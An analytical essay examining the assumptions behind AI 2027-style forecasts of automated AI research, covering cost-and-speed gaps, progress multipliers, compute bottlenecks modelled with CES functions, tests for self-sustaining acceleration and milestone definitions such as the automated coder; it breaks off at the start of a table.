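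In a December 2025 correction to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, the forecasters quantify the value of speed by squaring it, so an agent twice as fast is worth four ordinary ones. If the number of agents increases by a factor of N and their speed by a factor of S, the equivalent amount of ordinary-speed labour increases by a factor of N × S². For a superhuman coder (SC), this is 30 × 30², or 27,000.

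The exponent of 2 is an assumption, but it fits reasonably well with Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses about research progress. They guess that 30-fold speed multiplies the pace of progress by 7, and that a further 30-fold increase in the number of workers multiplies it by only 3. If the benefit of extra workers keeps diminishing at the same rate, matching the effect of 30-fold speed would take about 400 times as many workers, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.8.

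Running fewer, faster copies of a model on the same chips also reduces the total work they can do. Dean considers a model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) on 1,000 of the specialised chips he expects in 2027. A company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. The second option is 30 times as fast but has 440 times fewer copies, so total output falls by a factor of about 15. Output falls because the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every token. When hundreds of copies run together they share each fetch, but when only a few do, the chips spend most of their time fetching.

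### The cost-and-speed gap

The first AI able to do the top coder's job may be too slow and too expensive to count as an SC. One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two forecasting methods adds up the time needed to close several gaps between good benchmark results and an SC. The cost-and-speed gap begins with an AI that does the work at human cost and speed, and ends when the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has engineers, each 30 times as fast. Lifland estimated 6.9 months for this gap (80% interval: 1 to 48), Jurkovic 6 months (1 to 36) and FutureSearch 13.5 months (4.5 to 36). These estimates assume progress at the 2024 rate, and the forecasters adjust separately for AI speeding up research.

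Lifland first estimated how long the cost of a task would take to fall 30-fold. He relied partly on an Epoch AI analysis of prices from April 2023 to March 2025. Depending on the benchmark, the price per token of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, costs seemed to fall tenfold in four months between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though he considered this unusually quick. He concluded that a 30-fold fall might take between four months and a year and a half, then widened the range to between about one month and four years, partly for "good measure". His estimate of 6.9 months is the midpoint of the wider range on a logarithmic scale, so it depends heavily on how far he widened each end.

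Jurkovic assumed that costs fall tenfold per year, although the prices he quotes for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini imply a fall of more than twentyfold per year. He guessed that the first capable systems would cost 10 to 100 times too much, which would take one or two years to fix at his assumed rate. His median is shorter because he also thought companies might never let running costs climb that high, in which case the first such system could be cheap from the start.

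In one of several cases FutureSearch considered, costs had to fall 30-fold and fell 50-fold a year, so the gap would last about ten and a half months. In another, cost and speed each had to improve 30-fold, a combined 900-fold, and costs fell 10-fold a year, so it would last about three years. FutureSearch thought the second estimate too conservative, because AI might start out faster than people, and settled on one much closer to the first. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch later explained in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* that his team expected token costs to fall about 10-fold a year, not 50-fold, and that the disagreement over cost and speed added about seven months to their forecast.

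Lifland's reasoning also contained a mistake, which the December 2025 correction addresses. He had assumed that an AI that did a task for a thirtieth of the cost, and cost the same per second to run, would meet the requirement because it would be 30 times as fast. The speed is right, but an agent that finishes sooner because it needs fewer tokens still occupies just as many chips while it works. The company therefore can't run any more agents at once, so it wouldn't meet the part of the requirement that concerns the number of agents.

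The corrected calculation asks how long it would take to gain the equivalent of 27,000 times the labour. On the RE-Bench trend, agents need a tenth as many tokens every four months. This makes them ten times as fast but no more numerous, which is worth 10² = 100 times the labour, or 100³ = 1,000,000 times in a year:

log(27,000) / log(1,000,000) = 0.74 years

For Epoch AI's data, the correction supposes that over nine months the price per token falls 30-fold while models produce tokens twice as fast. The company can afford 30 times as many tokens, but each agent uses them up at twice the rate, so it gets only 15 times as many agents. Together with the doubled speed, this is worth 15 × 2² = 60 times the labour in nine months, or about 235 times in a year:

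log(27,000) / log(235) = 1.87 years

So the gap is about 9 months on one set of data and 22 on the other, both longer than Lifland's original figure. The exponent affects the gap less than the difference between 900 and 27,000 might suggest. If speed and numbers could be traded one for one, the company would need less extra labour, but each gain in speed would count for less. The same two calculations would then give about 12 and 18 months.

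The shorter estimate is weaker because it extends a single comparison between two models, a comparison Lifland himself had discounted. It also produces agents that are about 164 times as fast as people, but no more of them than before. To satisfy the definition, the company would have to slow the agents down by a factor of 5.5 and use the spare capacity to run 30 times as many. It could run only about 20 times as many, based on Dean's figures for a slowdown from 1,350 to 45 tokens per second, if the trade-off between speed and number of agents is even across that range.

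### What prices have done since

Most of Lifland's evidence concerned the price per token. The price per completed task is a better guide, because newer models often reason at length before answering and so use more tokens on the same problem.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, and focuses on models that were the cheapest for their level of performance. The cost fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about 12-fold a year on competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems and the closest of the three to an SC's work, the estimate was also about 5-fold a year, but it is based on only 13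 data points, and the 90% interval runs from a slight rise in cost to a 32-fold fall.

Part of these declines may come from sellers cutting their margins, which wouldn't help a company running its own model. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so their prices should stay close to cost. Those prices fell 4- to 5-fold a year on both the science and the mathematics questions. On the other hand, prices fell 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the bottom band. An SC would be at the top of what AI can do, so the faster rate may be more relevant.

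Epoch AI more recently estimated that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year. According to Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, the estimate comes from a study by Emberson and Roodman that tracks the cost of completing tasks since 2023 across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

Zhu's own estimate is far lower. He built a price index for the whole market, like the ones statistical agencies use for computers, by relating the list prices of hundreds of models to their capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%), and it didn't fall at all in the last seven months. His index averages over everything on sale, while the other estimates follow the cheapest model at a given level, so his index isn't a good guide to what a leading company could achieve internally. Even when he tracked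 only the cheapest fairly capable models, prices roughly halved each year, with wide uncertainty. He couldn't establish that the price per completed task fell, but most of his token counts came from a single later measurement, and he says they can't test Emberson and Roodman's result.

The length of the gap also depends on where it starts. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent training methods mainly help models make use of longer outputs, so better performance keeps costing more to run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability still falls fast. Gundlach and colleagues found both trends on the same benchmarks, with the cost of a given capability falling fast while the cost of running the best model of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

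For an SC, the relevant measure is cost relative to a human. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that AI bills are rising because models take on longer tasks. It finds that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the models have improved. In their other method, which extrapolates time horizons, Lifland and Jurkovic had similarly cut the adjustment for cost and speed to 4 months because AI was already five to ten times cheaper than people on average on METR's tasks.

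If the budget is fixed and the first capable AI costs as much per task as a human, the cost per task has to fall 900-fold before the company can run 30 times as many agents at 30 times the speed. If the AI starts at 3% of the human cost, its cost per task only has to fall 27-fold.

| Fall in price per year | Source of the rate | Time for a 900-fold fall | Time for a 27-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
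| 50-fold | Epoch AI, median per token, to March 2025 | 21 months | 10 months |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI, 2026 | 32 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | Schwarz, expected fall per token | 35 months | 17 months |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | 51 months | 25 months |
| 1.7-fold | Zhu, per token across the market | 13 years | 6 years |

These times would be longer if they included the extra cost of serving each agent quickly. They are also based on the company starting with one agent per researcher, which may be too few. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's example, Dean's $5 billion comes to about $3 million for each of the 1,700 researchers, so the company could run several agents per researcher even if each agent cost as much as a well-paid engineer.

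On the newer evidence, FutureSearch's 13.5 months looks reasonable if the first capable system is already much cheaper than a human, and too short if it isn't. Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians are hard to defend in either case. Even if the system starts out that cheap, closing the gap in 6.9 months would require prices to fall about 300-fold a year. Prices might fall that quickly for a capability as new as an SC's, but the 3% figure could be too optimistic a starting point, because it comes from tasks that models fail half the time. Making an AI reliable on projects that last for months may cost much more.

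## From a workforce of AI researchers to faster progress

A company still has to wait for its experiments to run, however cheap its AI workers become. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore separately estimate a progress multiplier for each milestone, which is how much it would speed up research. Their estimates are 5 for a superhuman coder (SC), 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). These estimates are based on guesses and on polls of a few people, but they largely determine how quickly one milestone follows another in the forecast.

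### What the multiplier compares

The multiplier compares how fast the leading AI company improves its algorithms when it uses AI as normal with how fast it would improve them if people had to do the work themselves. The company can't add much compute in either case. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest a limit of about 1% extra, which it could use only to try out better algorithms.

In the without-AI condition, researchers can still experiment on AI models and give AI a fixed role, such as generating synthetic training data, but they can't use it to choose experiments, write the code or improve the training process.

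This comparison uses a hypothetical human staff, as does the milestones' rule on the number of agents, so a company can't raise its multiplier by laying off researchers. The baseline for every company is the projected staff of the scenario's fictional leading company.

A multiplier of 25 means that algorithms improve 25 times as fast as they would if unaided people were working on the same problems at the same time. Those problems may be harder than today's, so the speedup relative to today may be smaller. If unaided people would by then progress at half of today's pace, a multiplier of 25 would mean 12.5 times today's pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for this in their estimates of how long people alone would need to reach each milestone. The measure breaks down for very advanced AI, because people might never make some discoveries on their own, and the multiplier for those would be infinite.

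### Why coding 100 times as fast gives a multiplier of 5

In the central case for an SC, people still choose the experiments, while AI agents write, run and monitor them. Coding goes about 100 times as fast, and the gain for research as a whole depends on what the company can do with so much coding labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess at five effects:

| Effect | Change in pace | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
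| Flexible priorities | 1.5 to 3 times | The company can concentrate its chips on the most valuable project |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times | Teams shift to research that needs less compute |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 times | Agents find bugs before a run and stop failed runs early |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times | One run can test more variables or rule out more explanations |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 times | Copies of one AI share blind spots |

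Flexible priorities matter most. Suppose a company's best team has 20% of the chips. If the company gave that team all its chips today, the team would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would mostly sit idle while people wrote code. With SCs, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished, so five times the chips could make it about five times as fast.

The five effects multiply to 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5. They note that an SC would also help a little with choosing experiments and could build better training environments, which would raise the figure. But planning and analysis might become bottlenecks sooner than they assume.

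The published interval is probably too narrow, and the forecasters say their real uncertainty is greater. Multiplying all the low ends gives 1.9, and multiplying all the high ends gives 18. The published interval is much narrower because high guesses for some effects tend to cancel out low guesses for others. But the same people made all five guesses, and if they were generally too optimistic about what abundant coding labor can do, the errors would compound.

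### Three estimates for a superhuman AI researcher

Once AI also has the research taste of the best human researchers, all research labour becomes faster and more plentiful. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the effect in three ways.

| Method | Multiplier (90% interval) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Listing separate speed-ups | 417 (130 to 1,900) | Their own guesses |
| Asking about compute cuts | 26 (8 to 139) | Informal polls of 185 and 6 people, and a survey of 8 |
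| Asking about an AI workforce | 24 (5 to 112) | Interviews with 5 people, and the same survey of 8 |

The figure of 417 comes from extending the list for the SC. The forecasters started from 5 and multiplied by 1.5 to 3 for each of three further gains: flexible priorities, debugging and stopping experiments early, and smaller experiments. Slightly fancier experiments added a little more. Better research taste contributed a factor of 2 to 8 because so many researchers can think about each decision, and another factor of 1.5 to 5 because each researcher is better. The forecasters then reduced the total by up to 70% for lack of diversity. They discarded the result because it "feels too high" and because they trusted the other two methods more.

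The estimate from compute cuts begins with a company whose staff all work 30 times as fast. For every hour they experience, they have a thirtieth of the compute they had before. How badly would that slow them down? In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers said how fast their research would go with a tenth of their compute. The answers ranged from 20% of the current pace to no slowdown at all, with a median of 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at leading companies needs more compute than these people's work. (The Twitter poll of 185 people only asked about having ten times more compute. The median answer was that research would go between 1.2 and 2 times as fast.)

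They then extended the 40% from a tenfold cut to a 30-fold one:

0.4^(log 30 / log 10) = 0.26

They give the answer as 0.22, apparently by mistake. Working 30 times as fast at 22% efficiency would make progress about 7 times as fast, and the correct figure would make it about 8 times as fast. The choice of 40% affects the result far more than this error does. Using the poll's median of 60% would give about 14 times, and using its lowest answer would give less than 3 times.

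Next they multiply by 3 because there are 30 times as many workers, who could watch every experiment and put more thought into each design. They multiply by another 2.5 because every SAR is as good as the company's best researcher. The 2.5 is the square root of 6.25, the result of their survey of eight researchers. They take the square root because they think today's staff is about halfway between all-median and all-best. Finally, they roughly halve the total because the SARs lack diversity, an adjustment they call a wild guess, and arrive at 26.

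The third method uses interviews that Davidson and colleagues conducted in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined that compute kept growing at its recent rate and that their company also had 30 AI copies of each person, working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of how fast AI capabilities would then progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current rate, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this, because about half of current progress comes from training compute, which the copies wouldn't speed up. They then multiply by 2.5 for the researchers' quality, which gives a final figure of about 24.

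They were surprised that these two methods agreed so closely, and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods use the same factor of 2.5 from the same eight people, and only the estimate from compute cuts includes the penalty for lack of diversity. The penalty seems to belong in both, since the interviewees imagined copies of a varied staff, whereas SARs would mostly be copies of one another. Applying it to the interview estimate would reduce that estimate to about 12. The answer also depends heavily on a poll of six people, so anything from 10 to 50 seems about as defensible as 25.

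The interviews also cast doubt on the SC's multiplier of 5. The same five people estimated separate speed-ups from better debugging, smaller experiments and so on, and these typically multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct estimate of the overall speed-up. Estimating effects one by one seems to produce totals that people don't believe when they consider the overall effect. The SC's multiplier comes entirely from such a list, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had no survey to check it against. They acknowledge that the implausible 417 is a reason to think 5 is too high.

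The last two multipliers build on the 25, so any error in it carries through to both. A SIAR is about ten times as good as the best human researcher, so its multiplier is 250. This assumes that ten times the skill makes research go ten times as fast. For ASI, the forecasters' method gave a further increase of about 18-fold, but they reduced it to 8-fold because they expected diminishing returns.

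The scenario ends with a multiplier of about 2,500. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a blog essay on the scenario's assumptions, suggests how the AI might reach it. The AI could choose experiments that are 10 times as informative, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and run each on a twenty-fifth of the compute. These gains multiply to 2,500, but the essay describes each one as a remarkable achievement.

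### From four years to about four months

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the multipliers to convert years of human work into calendar time. They think people working without AI would need about four years to get from an SC to a SAR, unless the first SC is already a SAR. AI makes the company 5 times as fast at the start of this period and 25 times as fast by the end. They assume the multiplier rises exponentially in between, so it grows by about half with each quarter of the way.

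The first year's worth of human work then takes about 2 months, the second 1.3 months, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.6. That adds up to 4.8 months, or 0.4 years. As a formula:

4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln(25/5) = 0.40 years

The median in their published simulation is lower, at 0.3 years, because the simulation includes the 15% chance that there is no gap to close. Including that chance reduces the median amount of human work from 4 years to about 3.4, and the same formula then gives 0.34 years. The four FutureSearch forecasters who considered this step had a combined median of 0.55 years.

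This step depends more on the SC's multiplier than on the SAR's. If the SAR's multiplier were 417 instead of 25, the time would fall from 0.40 to 0.18 years. If the SC's multiplier were 2 instead of 5, the time would rise to 0.73 years, because the company would spend much longer on the early part. The simulation varies the years of human work but keeps the multipliers fixed, so its 90th percentile of 0.95 years leaves out the uncertainty about how much AI would speed up research. Including that uncertainty would widen the range.

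### Amdahl's law and better experiments

Amdahl's law, on which Newman based his critique of AI 2027, can be written as a formula. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes 100 times as fast, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. For a fivefold speed-up, coding would have to take 81% of the time. Second Thoughts argues that even automating 80% of an engineer's work would fall well short of a fivefold speed-up, because progress depends on compute and data as well as talent. Its study of software engineering found that engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code.

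Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law assumes researchers keep doing the same work. If an AI were brilliant at choosing experiments but couldn't help carry them out, and carrying them out took half of researchers' time, the law implies that the AI could at most double their speed. But if the AI's experiments were ten times as valuable, the company would learn about ten times as much from the same amount of work, however long the other tasks took.

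The reasoning is sound, but it supports the multiplier for a SAR better than the one for an SC. A SAR is at least as good as the best people at choosing experiments, whereas an SC's taste may be no better than a below-average researcher's. With an SC, the company has to get around Amdahl's law by other means, such as using the extra coding labour to save compute. This is possible, but once the code has no bugs and every failed run stops early, more checking saves little.

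Under Amdahl's law, the speedup from a SAR is limited mostly by the work that no researcher can hurry. Thinking and coding go 30 times as fast by definition, but experiments still take time to run. If experiments took 20% of a project's time before the speedup, the project would go 4.4 times as fast. To reach a multiplier of 25, the company would also have to learn 5.7 times as much from each experiment. That is more than the 3.25-fold difference in taste that Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey found between a company's best and median researchers, although having 30 times as many researchers to think about each experiment would also help.

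Data from people could be another bottleneck, though Kokotajlo and Lifland expect synthetic data to ease it. If it doesn't, better experiments would help only as far as they reduce the need for human data.

### Whether labour can replace compute

The stronger objection is that researchers need chips to run experiments. They can't work out from theory alone which ideas will improve a model, so they have to test them. If the supply of chips is fixed, at some point more or better researchers may make almost no difference.

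Economists often represent this with a formula called a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function. Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, both equal to 1 at the start. The pace of progress Y is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α reflects how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ reflects how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero and K stays at 1, Y can't rise above α^(1/ρ), even with unlimited labour.

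Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calculates this ceiling for several values of ρ, with α at one half, in its research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table adds the speed-up from 27,000 times as much labour, which is equivalent to 30-fold increases in both speed and numbers in Lifland and Jurkovic's corrected forecast.

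| ρ | Speed-up with 27,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5.4 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 17 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 28 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 47 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 164 | none |

In the formula, a multiplier of 25 for a SAR thus corresponds to a ρ of roughly −0.15. The multipliers for later milestones require even weaker bottlenecks. A multiplier of 250 is possible only if ρ is above about −0.13, and one of 2,000 only if it is above about −0.09.

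Epoch AI researchers had used an estimate from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, to argue that progress driven by software alone would soon stall. Forethought reports that estimates from across the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, so even the most favourable barely allows a multiplier of 25.

Forethought gives several reasons not to apply these estimates to AI research. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automating research would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. An AI company could also choose the kinds of research that need the least compute, while a washing machine factory has little such freedom. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given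 ability.

A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter for algorithmic progress, and that more efficient algorithms don't allow more of those. Forethought points out that such experiments became much scarcer over the previous decade, as training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence that large experiments aren't strictly necessary at the current margin, but it doesn't show how far a company could go with a fixed supply of chips, because total compute for smaller experiments grew enormously over the same period.

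Forethought also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This judgement is based partly on conversations with AI researchers and partly on Kokotajlo and Lifland's own work, so it isn't an independent check on their multipliers. Forethought defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year, without more hardware. It puts the chance of one despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40%.

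### Estimates from AI companies' own spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the trade-off in AI companies directly. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries during this time. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, that would suggest that compute and labour can replace each other fairly easily.

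They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, and there is a ceiling only if they are complements. Their basic model gave 2.58, which would mean that compute is hardly a bottleneck. They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

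Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right. Their data are also weak, especially for the second model. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute in every company and every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate "badly wrong". Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which is further reason to doubt the assumption. The true elasticity could be almost anywhere between the two estimates, or outside them.

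It matters which side of 1 the elasticity is on, because this determines what a software-only explosion would require. Whitfill and Wu write the rate at which algorithms improve as

θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the research effort from labour and compute together, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how much existing advances help with the next one, and λ allows for duplicated effort. If labour and compute are substitutes, progress explodes when φ + λ is above 1. If they are complements, fixed compute eventually stops F from growing, so φ alone has to be above 1. But if φ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

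Compute can slow progress substantially even without imposing a ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill suppose that compute has a weight of about two thirds in research and that ρ is zero. Labour then accounts for only a third of the growth in research effort. This cuts the returns from adding AI researchers by a factor of about three, to below the level needed for progress to keep accelerating.

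Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate from compute cuts also implies that ρ is zero, although they don't put it that way. They assume that every tenfold cut in compute per hour of work reduces efficiency to 40% of its previous level, so greater speed always helps. Their method therefore includes a substantial compute bottleneck but assumes there is no hard ceiling.

### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model represents the bottleneck explicitly. It calculates the speed-up from the company's coding labour, its compute for experiments and its research taste. A CES formula combines coding labour and compute into the rate at which the company can run experiments, and the model multiplies this rate by research taste. In the median case, the formula's ρ is about −0.155, which makes coding labour and compute mild complements.

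Extra coding labour therefore helps less and less as compute becomes the main constraint. The forecasters are very unsure how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, and their 90% interval runs from 2 to about 200 times the normal pace. The new model gives less acceleration before coding is fully automatic than the model behind AI 2027, which is a large part of why its dates are later.

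Research taste has no such ceiling in the model, apart from a general limit on how good taste can get. In the fastest simulations, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of AI capabilities faster than the last, which the project calls a taste-only singularity. This happens if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as it does in 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings. In others, progress fizzles out until the company gets more compute.

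This part of the model expresses Kokotajlo and Lifland's reply to Amdahl's law mathematically and shows where they disagree with the sceptics. Forethought's version of the CES formula counts a smarter researcher as more labour, so the ceiling applies no matter how smart the AI is, whereas in the AI Futures Project's model taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so the ceiling applies only to coding. Two people could therefore agree on ρ and still expect very different speed-ups from a SAR. The evidence for treating taste this way is mainly researchers' opinions about how much better their best colleagues are.

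The model also leaves out some relevant possibilities. A company with abundant labour might speed up progress by turning to research that needs less compute, and a shortage of data could slow it down. Lifland adjusts his own forecasts by hand to account for both.

### Whether the acceleration would last

A large multiplier doesn't guarantee that progress keeps getting faster. A company could automate all its research, progress rapidly for a while, and then slow down as good ideas became harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automatable research from self-sustaining acceleration. It defines research as automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as people's at the same cost, and acceleration as self-sustaining only if progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and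 training compute. "Recursive self-improvement" can mean either, and in a note published by METR (2026), two of the same researchers say the term's many definitions have caused a lot of confusion.

Their test follows a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

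(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which gives a return to research of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. To keep the loop going, those 7 points have to triple research effort, so each point has to add about 15% to it.

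The actual figure seems to be lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly the same period, the productivity gain from using AI went from not clearly measurable to fourfold, as reported by Anthropic staff. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain works out at only 9% per point. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, though the productivity gain from each new point is probably growing.

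The comparison between the 9% gain and the 15% threshold depends heavily on uncertain estimates. The paper assumes threefold algorithmic progress a year, but it also lists an estimate of tenfold by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the reported gain. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than the paper assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The paper describes its calculation as rough, and the result supports little more than the conclusion that the loop isn't obviously above or below the threshold.

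An experiment by METR that the paper discusses also gives some direct evidence of what extra AI labour achieves. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, and their skill is well below a SAR's. Still, the experiment suggests that until AI has better taste, adding more agents may achieve much less than one would expect from the AI 2027 definitions.

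Training compute could be a further constraint. In separate work on algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements help large models more than small ones. If that is a basic feature of AI research, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might discover algorithms that they couldn't fully use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that companies looked for algorithms that benefit from more compute because they expected to have more every year, and that they might look for different ones if the supply were fixed.

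This wouldn't necessarily change the progress multiplier, since unaided people would face the same limit. But it would increase the number of years of human work that the multiplier divides.

Economists are still far from settling the question of experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model from October, leaves it for future research. The most convincing test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. A survey of managers at AI companies would be cheaper, and still considerably better than a Slack poll of six people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking the managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

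## Milestones defined by what happens when humans or AIs are removed

Several forecasters now define milestones by how much a company's progress would slow if it lost its engineers or its AI. A manager can probably guess this more easily than what an AI workforce 30 times as fast as people would achieve. These definitions don't need separate requirements for skill, speed and numbers, because anything that affects the company's output counts.

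### The automated coder

In a brief explanation, the AI Futures Project says it replaced the superhuman coder (SC) with the automated coder (AC) as its headline milestone because AC has "a weaker efficiency requirement". The change also suits the project's new model, in which extra coding labour brings diminishing returns, so 30-fold speed and numbers wouldn't mark a particular turning point. AC marks the point where people are no longer needed for coding and the model's focus shifts to research taste.

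Both milestones allow the AI workers 5% of the company's compute. On that budget, SCs have to do the work of at least 900 top coders for every researcher at the company, while ACs only have to match the company's existing coders. The AC threshold for work done per chip is therefore at least 900 times lower. An AC also doesn't have to cost less than people. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's example, 5% of the company's compute costs about $3 million a year per researcher, so an AC that used all of it could easily cost more than the staff it replaced.

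The December 2025 post describes an AC as able to fully automate a company's coding, "replacing the project's entire coding staff". The exact test, given in a footnote, involves a hypothetical present-day company that removes all its human coders and lets the AI use 5% of the compute. The AI is an AC if the company would then go as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, reworded the definition of AC. It is now the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's August 2026 update keeps this definition.

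An AI can pass either test while the company still needs people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's output is 100 when people and AI work together, 40 without the AI and 60 without the people. Losing the people would cut output by 40 and losing the AI would cut it by 60, so the company would rather lose the people. The AI also passes the footnote's test, since it produces more alone than the people do alone. But nobody running this company would want to replace the coding staff, because that would cut output by 40%. The phrase in the main text of the December post suggests a higher bar than the footnote sets.

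Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, relies on AI but is still needed. Fortune (2026) reported that he told a podcast he hadn't edited a line of code by hand since November, but that he still checks what the AI writes because it has to be correct and safe. AC depends on whether a team would lose more without its AI or without its engineers, and his account doesn't settle that for his team.

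The two tests can still give different results, because the December version fixes the company's staff and compute at present-day levels, while the April version depends on how the company is organised when it faces the choice. If it has already cut its engineers from 500 to 50, laying off the last 50 may do little harm, while giving up AI would be disastrous. Kokotajlo and Lifland had avoided this problem in their definition of SC by counting the staff the company would have had without automation.

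Reliance on AI has a similar effect. Suppose the engineers in the invented company get out of practice, and the code grows until only AI can keep track of it. Output without AI might then fall from 40 to 20. An AI that could produce only 30 by itself would pass the April test, although it would fail against the original 40. The company would have reached the milestone because its people had become less able to work without AI.

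### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra of METR applies the same reasoning to whole sectors of the economy in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits. She starts with farming, where removing machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%. Removing people would cut them by 100%, because tractors and harvesters don't plant or reap anything by themselves. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

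Her stages are:

- Adequacy: removing all the people costs less than 100% of output, so the machines can make at least some progress alone.
- Parity: removing the AIs slows progress more than removing the people.
- Supremacy: removing the people increases output.

AI has reached supremacy in chess. A person paired with a chess program can at best defer to it on every move, so including the person adds expense without improving play.

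Cotra had used a related test in her predictions for 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence. She counted AI research as fully automated, or nearly so, if firing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She calls the threshold arbitrary. She imagines people at such a company setting broad goals, such as finding training methods that need less data, while thousands of AI agents run the experiments. A company might therefore pass the test while people there are still doing something useful.

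The table applies these tests to farming and to five invented companies. Output with both people and machines is 100 in every row.

| Case | Output without AIs or machines | Output without people | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
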